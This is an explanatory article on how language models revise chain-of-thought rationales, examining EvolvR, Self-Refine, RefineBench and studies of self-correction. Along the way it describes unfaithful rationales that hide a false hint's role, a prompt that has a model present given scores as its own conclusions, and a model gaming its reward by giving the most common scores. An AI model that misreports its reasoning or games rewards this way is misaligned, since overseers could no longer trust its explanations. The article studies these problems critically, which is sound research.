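# How language models revise their own chain-of-thought rationales

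## What a model does when it revises its own reasoning

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it answers a question, and it can later rewrite that reasoning to make it clearer or shorter. Developers often ask for such a rewrite on the condition that the answer stays the same, and some then train a model on the rewritten text. Even when the answer stays the same, the rewritten text can give quite different reasons for it.

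A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The prompt (the model's input) asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and tells the model to think step by step. In a typical response, the model notes that one side is missing, finds it with the Pythagorean theorem (25 + 144 = 169, whose square root is 13), and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 cm. Writing the steps down often improves accuracy. A model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so once the model has written "13", the last sum is easy.

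A chain of thought is a rationale when we read it as the stated reasons for a particular conclusion. The conclusion may be a verdict, a score the model gives an essay, or a number, as in the triangle example.

Some chains of thought already contain revision. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short chains, which go through a few steps in sequence, from the long chains of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In a long chain, the model can return to an earlier step, find it wrong and try another route before it answers. Revising a finished rationale is different because the model has already answered and writes a second text to replace the first.

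### Reasoning as training data

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Where the examples include reasoning, each has three parts, which Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, write as a question x, an answer y and a reasoning text r. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y, r | x)

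The sum runs over all the examples, and p_θ(y, r | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the reasoning r and the answer y given only the question x. A lower L means that the model is more likely to write texts like the examples. The formula treats words of the reasoning and words of the answer alike, so the model being trained, called the student, learns the manner of the reasoning as well as its result. The student may be the same model that wrote the text or a smaller one.

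Developers generate reasoning for this purpose because they rarely find it ready-made. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) notes that the datasets developers use to adapt reasoning models often contain answers but no reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning can make the trained model less capable. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model learned to operate websites from a stronger model's recorded sessions and completed 41.5% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data but kept the actions, the figure fell to 33.6%.

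The student model does not need every line of the reasoning it trains on. Hwang and colleagues cut the middle out of each reasoning text. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 75.2 on three benchmarks after training on the cut texts, compared with 73.5 after training on the full ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gain was only about half a point. These differences are small, but they suggest that developers have some freedom to edit reasoning before they train on it.

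Before training, developers usually apply a correctness filter, which keeps only the rationales whose final answer matches the known one. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) put 1,800 questions on economic reasoning to the model QwQ-32B and told it to place its final choice in a marked box. A program compared each boxed choice with the correct one, and 868 rationales passed. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard recipe of sampling chains of thought, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them.

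The filter is easy to run because it checks only the final answer, but this means it misses errors in the reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that calculates the missing side of the triangle as 16, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. The chain still reaches the correct answer of 30 cm, so a correctness filter would keep it. The filter also removes from the training set every question the model could not solve, which in the economics case was more than half of them. Developers who want to keep those questions have a reason to show the model the answer.

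### The second pass

In self-refinement, a model revises its own text. The simplest form has three steps. First, the model receives a question and writes a rationale with a conclusion. It then receives a new prompt to revise that rationale, which contains the question, the first rationale and instructions on what to improve and what to leave alone. Finally, the model writes a new rationale in full.

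In this last step, the model generates the entire text again with the old version in its context, whereas a human editor who changes one sentence leaves the others untouched. The model has to copy even the sentences that stay the same, and any sentence can change slightly in the copying, including those the model wasn't asked to change. Drift is the general term for changes of content between the original reasoning and the revised text.

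The "refinement agent" that papers often describe is usually the same model given a different prompt, not a second model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines an agent by its underlying model, prompt and tools, and observes that most multi-agent systems use the same underlying model for every agent. In its experiments, one model played all the roles in turn within a single conversation. This worked about as well as using separate agents and cost less.

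A prompt for revising reasoning can be quite short. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (2025) uses one that describes the model as "a skilled editor" and instructs it to make a passage better organized, more coherent and more accurate while keeping its core ideas. In *EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a system for scoring stories, the refinement agent is also a model prompted to rework its own analysis without changing the score.

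The same model writes and revises the rationale, so a misunderstanding that caused an error in the first text may well lead the model to approve that error in the second. The model also has no special memory of the first pass. If it revises in a fresh conversation, it has only the question and the written rationale, with no record of the internal computation that produced the rationale.

Revised text has two uses, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) treats as separate stages in a model's lifecycle. In the first, the revision improves the current answer and the model's parameters do not change. In the second, developers collect revised texts, select among them and train on the result. A poor revision spoils only one answer in the first use, but in the second, a model trained on it may repeat the same fault when answering new questions.

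### What a revision can preserve

An instruction to improve a rationale "without changing it" is ambiguous about what must stay the same. This could be the conclusion, the argument, or the rationale's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects what produced the answer.

The conclusion is the easiest to check, because a program can compare two scores or two numbers. The argument is harder to check. It stays the same only if the revised text gives the same reasons and each reason plays the same role in reaching the conclusion. If an objection decided the verdict in the first version but is only a passing remark in the second, the argument has changed.

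A reviser can keep a rationale's conclusion but replace the argument for it. Suppose a model rates a short story 2 out of 5 for coherence and writes: "The plot builds steadily, but the story breaks off in the middle of the chase and neither thread comes to an end. The ending is too abrupt." A reviser, told to make this flow better and leave the score alone, returns: "The story has a clear direction, but the heroine is Marta in the first scene and Greta in the third, and the reader loses track of who is speaking. The names are inconsistent." The score is still 2. Both complaints might be true of the story, and the second version might even be better criticism. But it no longer mentions the abrupt ending, so an author who followed it would correct the names and leave the ending as it was. A correctness filter that compares scores would accept both versions.

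Whether a rationale is faithful depends on how the model reached its decision as well as on what the text says. Barez and colleagues call a rationale faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the model's decision. Suppose the prompt in their triangle example also contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the hint into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the figure came from. The written steps then look like a calculation, although the answer came from the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information passing from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and unfaithful reasoning as information passing directly from the prompt to the answer.

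Suppose the model in the story example gave a 2 because the story was short, and that it tends to mark short stories down. Neither rationale mentions length, so neither is faithful, and a reviser that preserved the point about the ending would have preserved a false account. A more faithful revision would have to abandon the original argument. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a rewriting prompt with a similar aim, which is to produce reasoning from which a reader could predict the model's answer to an altered version of the question, not to improve flow.

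Timing is also a difficulty, because Barez and colleagues require the conclusion to depend causally on the reasoning. A rationale that the model writes after the score is settled cannot have caused the score and can at best describe what did.

### With and without the answer in view

A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts based on its prompt and samples one of them. It can therefore produce different rationales for the same question, and changing the prompt changes which rationales are likely. In answer-blind writing, the prompt contains the question but not the correct answer, so the model samples from P(rationale | question), the distribution of rationales given the question. In answer-conditioned writing, the prompt also contains the correct answer and asks for reasoning that reaches it, so the model samples from P(rationale | question, answer). This encourages rationalization,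 which is reasoning written to justify an answer already fixed.

*TraceForge* (2026) uses answer-conditioned writing, fine-tuning a model on 10,000 conversations to fill in missing reasoning when given everything else, including the final answer. The generated reasoning looks fairly authentic. A separate model, acting as judge, gave it an average probability of 0.54 of being genuine, compared with 0.66 for genuine reasoning. These scores measure resemblance, but not whether the reasoning is correct or whether a student could use it.

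The student will have to work without the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between training and use, in which the training texts come from the second distribution but the student has to produce texts from the first. In the triangle example, a writer who knows that the perimeter is 30 cm can subtract 5 and 12, see that the third side must be 13, and present 13 as though it followed from the theorem. The text may contain no false statement, but the writer found 13 by working back from the answer, which a student with a new triangle can't do. Peng and colleagues characterize such reasoning as linear, confident and "non-exploratory", a style that fails when the answer is unknown.

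Filtering for correct answers does not prevent this problem, since a rationale written toward the right answer will nearly always end with it. Lee and colleagues found that a student model scored 16.2 percentage points lower on a test of competition mathematics when it learned from rationales written with knowledge of the answer rather than without it, although they found no loss on multiple-choice tests. Showing a model the answer before it writes a rationale goes back at least to STaR, a 2022 self-training method that did this for problems the model had failed to solve.

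Revision complicates the distinction because the model always sees an answer, the one in its first draft. If the model is told that this answer is correct and must not be changed, the revision is answer-conditioned, even if the model wrote the first draft blind. By contrast, the model in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solves a mathematics problem and then rewrites its own solution to remove detours, without access to the verified solution at either stage. A program uses the verified solution only afterwards, to check the answer. It accepts the rewrite if the answer is correct and the text is shorter than the original, ends properly and meets some requirements of form.

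In this arrangement, the model's first answer may already be correct, but the prompt doesn't confirm that, and the model can still reach a different one.

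## EvolvR: revising story evaluations while the score stays fixed

In EvolvR, the reviser's prompt states that the answer is correct and must not be changed. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba and Peking University, built the system to train a model that scores short stories much as human readers do. They released the paper's first version in August 2025 and published a revised one in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The two versions report the same figures for the revision pipeline but differ on who wrote the rationales.

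The answers in EvolvR are human ratings. In HANNA, the dataset used in most of the experiments, people rated stories from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. HANNA doesn't include the raters' reasons. A second dataset, StoryER, includes reasons people wrote, but the researchers had language models write new ones instead of training on those.

Training on the scores alone had worked badly. The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward that rose as a model's predicted scores got closer to the human ones. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The model had learned to give mainly the most common scores, which brought a fair reward without judging the story. When Qwen3-8B trained instead on rationales that ended in the scores,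 the correlation reached 0.61.

### Ten rationales for each pair of stories

EvolvR scores stories two at a time. Wang and colleagues found that HANNA's raters agreed more about the difference between two stories than about the score of a single one. Agreement on coherence rose from 0.484 to 0.590, but agreement on empathy and engagement hardly changed, and agreement on complexity fell slightly.

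The researchers assembled 80,000 pairs of stories, sampled so that every combination of scores, such as (1, 2), (3, 5) or (4, 4), appeared about equally often. Models then wrote rationales for each pair in five personas: an academic, an artist, a pragmatist, a sharp-tongued reader and a casual internet user. They did this with the stories in both orders, because a model's judgment can depend on which story comes first. This produced ten rationales per pair, or 800,000 in all.

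The prompt for this first draft contains both stories, the dimension and both human scores, so the rationale is answer-conditioned. The prompt also requires the model to conceal this by presenting the score as following from the analysis, in the form "because of xx analysis process, therefore the story score is xx". The finished text therefore reads as if a judge had compared the stories and arrived at the scores, although humans had already assigned them.

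The prompt includes a sample rationale that shows how much freedom this leaves. It compares two stories for engagement, one scored 2 and the other 5. The story scored 5, about a firefighter, is hard to follow. The narrator looks down at his own "crumpled up carcass", a woman who has died calls him a hero, and he flips on a "power chord". The rationale criticizes the other story for jumping between unrelated scenes, but it credits this one with "a more structured narrative arc" and mentions the confusing parts only as a small reservation. If the scores had been reversed, a writer could have made the firefighter story's jumps the main complaint. The 5 may still reflect how much someone enjoyed the story, but the rationale attributes it to structure, and nothing in HANNA confirms that.

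The five personas are another reason for the same doubt. They produce different arguments for the same two scores, and the designers want this variety in the training data. So even before any revision, the score does little to determine the argument.

### The refinement step

Before refinement, a rule check filters the evaluations for correctness by using text patterns to look for the exact human scores. The model that wrote the evaluations had those scores in its prompt, so the check mostly catches slips. It is still necessary because the refinement prompt treats any scores in the text as correct.

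A model then receives the evaluation instructions and the existing rationale, scores included, and writes a new version. The step and the check that follows it can be written as

r′ ~ p_θ(· | x, r, s\*), with r′ kept only if s(r′) = s\*

Here x is the instructions and the two stories, r is the old rationale, s\* is the pair of human scores, and r′ is the revised rationale, which the model samples. The function s(r′) gives the scores that the program extracts from r′. The model receives r as an input when it writes the revision, but the condition for keeping r′ does not depend on r.

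Wang and colleagues say refinement aims to improve logical flow, clarity and persuasiveness "without altering the underlying judgment". They don't mention any of these qualities in the prompt in their appendix. Instead, they ask the model to find places where the analysis does not match the score, such as when the analysis treats one story as far worse than the other but the scores are close. The model lists the problems it finds, then writes the revised result. In the prompt, they call the final score "absolutely correct" and write that if there is any issue, "the evaluation and scoring process should be revised". In practice, the "underlying judgment" is only the score, and the model may change any of the reasons.

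Suppose a human reader gave a story 4 out of 5 for coherence. (EvolvR uses two stories, but this example uses one.) The first rationale reads: "The lighthouse keeper's brother drowns in the second paragraph and knocks at the door in the fifth, with no explanation. The storm that opens the story never comes up again. Score: 4."

This analysis lists two faults and no merits, so it does not support a score of 4. The prompt forbids lowering the score to 2 to match the analysis, so the model has to keep the 4 and rewrite the analysis: "The story keeps to one place and one night, and each scene leads into the next. The brother's return has no explanation, but this suits the ghostly mood. Score: 4."

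The second version may be fairer. If the story does keep to one place and one night, the first draft missed a merit that the person who gave the story a 4 may have had in mind. But the revision no longer mentions the forgotten storm, and it treats the brother's return as atmosphere rather than a mistake. Because the score was fixed, the reviser had to make some change of this kind whatever the story was like. A reviser can satisfy the prompt by finding a merit that the draft overlooked or by excusing a fault that the draft described correctly, and the prompt includes no instruction to prefer the first.

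The score itself may also be wrong. On HANNA, the raters' agreement about single stories ranged from 0.484 for coherence to 0.607 for complexity, so there must be many ratings that another reader would dispute. Using a rating as the target is reasonable because the student has to learn from something, but when the rating was careless and the draft described real faults, the reviser has to replace the draft's better judgment with an argument for the careless rating.

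### The contradiction test and the confidence test

Rationales that pass the second rule check go through two further filters. For the contradiction test, the researchers take a rationale that favors story A, swap the two scores so that B appears to win, and ask a model whether the analysis still fits the scores. If the model judges that it does, they discard the original rationale, because an argument that can support either result is too vague. For example, "Both stories have good ideas and some weak passages" would fail, while "A resolves the chase, while B breaks off in the middle of it" would pass because it conflicts with a higher score for B.

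This test is a sensible way to remove empty praise and blame. One rationale that failed it, shown in the published appendix, recast obvious flaws as sophisticated artistic choices and played down real strengths. A fixed score encourages this kind of writing, so it is useful that the test caught a case.

It won't catch all of them, because it mainly tests the direction of the argument. In a comparison with a weaker story, the revised lighthouse rationale would probably pass easily, since its praise would clash with a low score. The prompt also asks the model for a general verdict on whether the story, the analysis and the scores in the corrupted copy are reasonable together. If the rationale mentioned an event that never happens in the story and the model objected to that, its "no" would look the same as a detected contradiction, and the rationale would survive. The swap also changes nothing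 when both stories have the same score, as in the (4, 4) pairs that the sampling deliberately includes.

In the confidence test, a model reads the instructions and the rationale without the final scores. At the point where it would write a score, the researchers take its logits, the raw numbers from which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text. They compare only the logits for the scores 1 to 5:

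P(y = y\* | input, rationale) = e^L(y\*) / (e^L(1) + e^L(2) + e^L(3) + e^L(4) + e^L(5))

L(j) is the logit for score j, and y\* is the human score. EvolvR keeps the rationale if y\* has the highest probability of the five scores. For example, if the human score is 4 and the probabilities for scores 1 to 5 are 5%, 10%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the rationale stays even though the model gives the human score only a 35% chance. With five options, the highest probability can be barely above 20%, so the rule is weaker than Wang and colleagues' claim that the remaining rationales "decisively" lead the model to the right score.

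The test suits the purpose of the data, because the student will write its own analysis before its score and so should train on analyses from which the score can be predicted. The first lighthouse draft lists two faults but gives a 4, so it would probably lead the model toward a 2 and fail. The revised draft would probably pass. Refinement therefore helps a rationale pass the confidence test by making its reasons match its score, but the test cannot detect that the revision left out the storm.

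The confidence test may also favor rationales that sound certain. The published example of a rationale that fails is full of words like "might", "could be" and "perhaps". Some rationales like this are vague because they lack substance, but others may hedge because the story is a borderline case, where a careful human judge would hedge too. If the filter removes both kinds, the student model is trained on fewer examples of justified doubt.

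### How many rationales survive

The appendix gives the number of rationales left after each stage. The last column shows the loss at each stage as a share of the rationales that entered it.

| Stage | Rationales left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 800,000 | |
| First rule check | 743,671 | 7.0% |
| Refinement and second rule check | 686,219 | 7.7% |
| Contradiction test | 603,182 | 12.1% |
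| Confidence test | 536,177 | 11.1% |

Refinement and its recheck removed 57,452 rationales. This isn't necessarily the number of times the reviser judged a story differently, because it may also have altered a score despite the instruction or written the answer in a form that the program could not read. The first rule check removed almost the same share when the writer only had to state the scores it had been given. Ordinary slips may therefore explain much of the second loss as well, although the counts aren't enough to confirm this.

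The published version, however, shows a rationale that the refinement agent rejected because it criticized a story as incoherent and also praised its "excellent execution". If the agent can reject rationales as well as rewrite them, some of the 57,452 rationales had correct scores but faulty arguments.

The table shows only that the 686,219 surviving evaluations have the right scores. Some may be identical to their first drafts, others may be lightly edited, and others may make entirely new arguments. No check in the pipeline compares the old argument with the new one, so how much the arguments changed is unknown.

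For the published version, Wang and colleagues added an outside test of quality. They sampled 1,000 rationales from each stage and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.22 for the first drafts to 3.45 after the first rule check, 3.57 after refinement and its recheck, 3.61 after the contradiction test and 3.65 at the end. GPT-4o also compared retained rationales with rejected ones about the same pair of stories. It preferred the retained one in 71.5% of cases at the refinement stage and in 75.1% to 77.2% at the other three.

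The rise of 0.12 at the refinement stage is only tentative evidence that rewriting improves rationales, because the earlier rise at the first rule check is larger than that check can explain. The check rewrites nothing and only discards 7% of the texts. Even if every discarded text had received the lowest possible rating of 1, removing them would have raised the average from 3.22 to about 3.39, but the average of GPT-4o's ratings after the check was 3.45. Sampling error could account for the difference, but it could then also account for a good part of the 0.12 rise.

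The preference figures compare rationales that passed the stage with ones that did not. The rejected group includes texts with missing or wrong scores, which any judge would tend to mark down, so the figures don't show whether refinement helps. Testing that would require GPT-4o to compare the same rationale before and after revision. Even that comparison would measure only quality and wouldn't show whether the argument had stayed the same.

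The limitations section of the published paper acknowledges part of this difficulty. It says there is still no cheap way to verify why a retained rationale is better than a rejected one, and that checking the intermediate texts requires expensive outside judges or human experts.

### What refinement adds to accuracy

The most direct evidence on refinement comes from an ablation, which trains versions of a system with different parts present and compares the results. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the trained evaluator's scores and the human scores on HANNA. Each middle row shows the baseline with one component added.

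| Configuration | Pearson correlation | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5682 | |
| With five personas | 0.5941 | 0.0259 |
| With rule check | 0.5816 | 0.0134 |
| With refinement | 0.5839 | 0.0157 |
| With contradiction test | 0.5989 | 0.0307 |
| With confidence test | 0.5807 | 0.0125 |
| Full system | 0.6155 | 0.0473 |

Refinement adds 0.0157 to the baseline, about half as much as the contradiction test adds. In the full pipeline, a rule check always follows refinement. If the refinement row includes that check, refinement should be compared with the rule check alone, and the gain shrinks to 0.0023.

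Either figure is small next to the variation in the evaluator's results. EvolvR scores a story by pairing it with other randomly chosen stories, and the researchers tested different numbers of partners. The fully trained model reached a correlation of 0.6224 with one partner, 0.5852 with two, and 0.6155 with four. The largest gap, with no change in training, is 0.037, more than twice the gain from refinement. The ablation gives one figure for each configuration, without repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.0157 could easily be chance.

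The rows may also differ in more than the component named. Filtering leaves fewer rationales to train on, while refinement changes their wording. The table doesn't include an experiment that isolates refinement by training one model on the first drafts and another on revised versions of the same drafts, with everything else equal. It also lacks a run of the full system without refinement, which would at least show how much the step contributes to the pipeline.

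Wang and colleagues conclude that the components have a "powerful synergistic effect". Synergy would normally mean that the components together produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Here the five separate gains add up to 0.0982, and the full system gains 0.0473, slightly less than half of that. The components seem to overlap a good deal, perhaps because several of them remove the same bad rationales. The filters alone might then provide some of the benefit attributed to refinement in the table.

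Other design choices have much larger effects. Training Qwen3-8B on rationales about pairs of stories instead of single stories raised the correlation from 0.5302 to 0.6092. That gain is five times the one from refinement, and all four models the researchers tested did better with pairs. The results also show that answer-conditioned rationales can be useful training data for story evaluation, although Lee and colleagues found that they did harm in competition mathematics. Answer-blind rationales might have been better still, but the researchers didn't compare the two.

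The researchers also used the finished evaluator as a reward model, which supplies the reward signal when another model trains by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote stories, and the evaluator scored each one against a second story. The reward was a weighted sum of the story's score (0.8), its advantage over the other story (0.1) and a term for length (0.1). The rationale's wording is not part of this sum, so the story-writing model would receive the same reward if the evaluator gave the right score for the wrong reasons.

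Four professional screenwriters rated the resulting stories. The average rating rose from 3.464 for the untrained model to 3.589 for the trained model, whose stories won 64% of direct comparisons between the two. Coherence fell slightly, from 4.34 to 4.25. The published paper calls the overall improvement moderate. Someone using EvolvR to get comments on a draft would depend on the evaluator's explanations, which the screenwriters did not rate. Neither their ratings nor the correlations help much in judging those explanations.

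### Who wrote the rationales

The names of EvolvR's components suggest that a single model improves its own work. The model "self-synthesizes" rationales, and Self-Rule, Self-Refinement, Self-Attack and Self-Confidence agents process them. Wang and colleagues describe refinement as prompting the model to review and rewrite "its own rationale".

The appendix of the August 2025 version, however, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3 wrote the first drafts. These commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are far more capable than the open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters that the researchers trained as evaluators. On this account, EvolvR's evaluators learn from the reasoning of stronger models rather than from their own. Whether the refinement counts as self-refinement depends on which model revised which draft. If Claude revised a draft by Gemini, it might have caught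 different faults than Gemini would have, because the two models have different tendencies.

According to the same appendix, professional screenwriters reviewed and refined all the rationales, checking that they were logically sound and matched the target scores. Reviewing 800,000 rationales at one minute each would take more than 13,000 hours, so the screenwriters may have seen only a sample. If they did edit a large share, part of any improvement in the reasoning is due to them, and the ablation doesn't measure their contribution.

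According to the appendix of the published version, unnamed open-source models wrote the drafts. That passage no longer includes the sentence about the screenwriters' review. Yet the attrition counts and ablation results are identical to those in the first version. If both versions report the same experiment, one of the two descriptions must be wrong. It is therefore uncertain whether EvolvR is a case of a model revising its own reasoning.

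Later work on story evaluation has not settled this. *StoryAlign* (2026) introduces reward models called StoryReward and tests them by their choices. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 stories for each prompt, several reward models each picked the best, and a separate method scored the picks. StoryReward's picks scored higher. Like EvolvR's correlations, this experiment measures the quality of an evaluator's verdicts but not of its reasons.

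The conference's page for EvolvR lists no code. Wang and colleagues promise to release their annotation guidelines, the combined human scores and 500 story pairs with detailed human annotations. They do not list the rationales from before and after refinement, which other researchers would need to measure how much the arguments changed.

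## Self-Refine: a model criticizes and revises its own output

EvolvR's refinement agent lists the problems in a rationale and then rewrites it. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had already proposed this combination of criticism and revision as a general way to improve a model's output. Self-Refine lets the model change its answer along with the rest of the text. Tests of the method and its successors show how often the new answer is worse.

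### Three prompts and a loop

In Self-Refine, one model does all the work with three prompts, for the first draft, the feedback and the revision. Each prompt includes a few worked examples. If x is the task, M is the model and ‖ means that one text follows another, the steps are

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

Here y₀ is the first draft, fb_t is the feedback on draft t, and y_(t+1) is the next draft. The revision prompt contains all the drafts and feedback so far, which should help the model avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the feedback contains a signal, such as a high score, that the draft needs no more work. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and normally used the last draft as the result.

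In one example from Self-Refine, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then generates feedback that the program is slow and could use the formula N(N + 1)/2, and it revises the program to use the formula. Both programs return the same total, so a programmer would want this change. Revising a rationale in the same way would replace the argument for the answer, even if the answer stayed the same.

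The worked examples encourage feedback that points to a specific phrase and proposes a specific change. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, the method scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The differences were smaller in code optimization, where the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

### Large gains in writing, almost none in mathematics

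Self-Refine did best on open-ended tasks. On one that asks for a sentence including up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's coverage score rose from 15% to 45%. In dialogue, the refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons and the original replies 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues count this as a gain of 49.2 points, which seems about twice as large as it should be, because the two figures are shares of the same comparisons and equally good replies would have received 50% each.

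Self-Refine barely improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%.

The difference depends mostly on how easily the model can find a fault. A missing concept is easy to see in a finished sentence, and many different sentences would be acceptable. A word problem has one right answer, and the error may be a single wrong operation in a chain that otherwise reads well. ChatGPT's feedback on the math problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points, which shows that the model could repair some of the errors it had missed.

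Some of Self-Refine's gain on writing tasks came from the prompts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that Self-Refine's later prompts described the 30-concept task more fully than its first prompt did. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in a single step. Running Self-Refine on the resulting drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

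### Right answers that become wrong

Huang and colleagues also tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. CommonSenseQA, the second test in the table, consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
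|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The figures for GPT-4 and Llama 2 come from samples of 200 questions, so small differences mean little. GPT-3.5 was tested on 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, and its drop in accuracy is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it toward one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. Its changes more often turned a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

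Such losses might occur because the prompt hints at an error, so the researchers tried several wordings. Even with a neutral prompt, in which they told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", its GSM8K accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round. Another wording lowered accuracy by only half a point, but none raised it.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested how a chemistry model responds when told that its answer is wrong, whether or not it is. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

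Some arithmetic shows why revision is especially risky for a model that is usually right. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, b the share of correct answers that revision breaks, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

Revision raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy before revision, f is the fraction of wrong answers that revision corrects, and b is the fraction of right answers that it makes wrong. For a model that is right 95% of the time, f must be more than 19 times b.

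In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solve the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and it got 156 right. They then prompted it to check for errors and always write out the final function. The model fixed 4 of its 8 wrong programs but broke 51 of the 156 correct ones, so accuracy fell from 95.1% to 66.5%.

### Why fixing the conclusion helps, and what can still go wrong

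A reviser that is not allowed to change the conclusion has b = 0 and f = 0, so accuracy cannot change. This restriction is useful when the conclusion is already known to be right. Huang and colleagues ran a related experiment in which a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched. GPT-3.5 then rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, because revision could not undo a correct answer and the model had more than one try at the other questions. EvolvR supplies the target score from the start.

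A conclusion that is held fixed can still be wrong, as with a careless rating in EvolvR. Holding it fixed also doesn't make the model better at finding errors, so the reviser can still approve a faulty step, just as ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own arithmetic.

The tendency to change things when asked for a review probably remains too, but when the answer is fixed, it can affect only the reasons. Huang and colleagues could detect harmful revisions because accuracy fell. With a fixed answer, accuracy stays the same even if a revision makes the reasons worse.

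### RefineBench: revision with and without guidance

The models in the 2023 experiments did not write the long chains of thought in which later reasoning models often check their own steps. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models revise better. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from Korean universities, law questions from the California bar exam, and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 grades each answer, which passes only if it satisfies the whole checklist.

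Each model has five turns, one for the first answer and four for revisions. In self-directed revision, it receives no feedback and may stop early. In guided revision, it receives the checklist items that its last answer failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-directed | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
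| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.5 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points overall, and many scored lower than before. The all-or-nothing marking hides some progress, since an answer that goes from five satisfied items to nine still fails. Results also varied by field; in law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without guidance and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

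The guided scores measure an easier task than self-correction, because the feedback comes from the same checklist used for grading. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item can reveal what the answer should contain. In a more informative intermediate test, they showed two models the full checklist without saying which items the models had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 4.7% to 48.2%.

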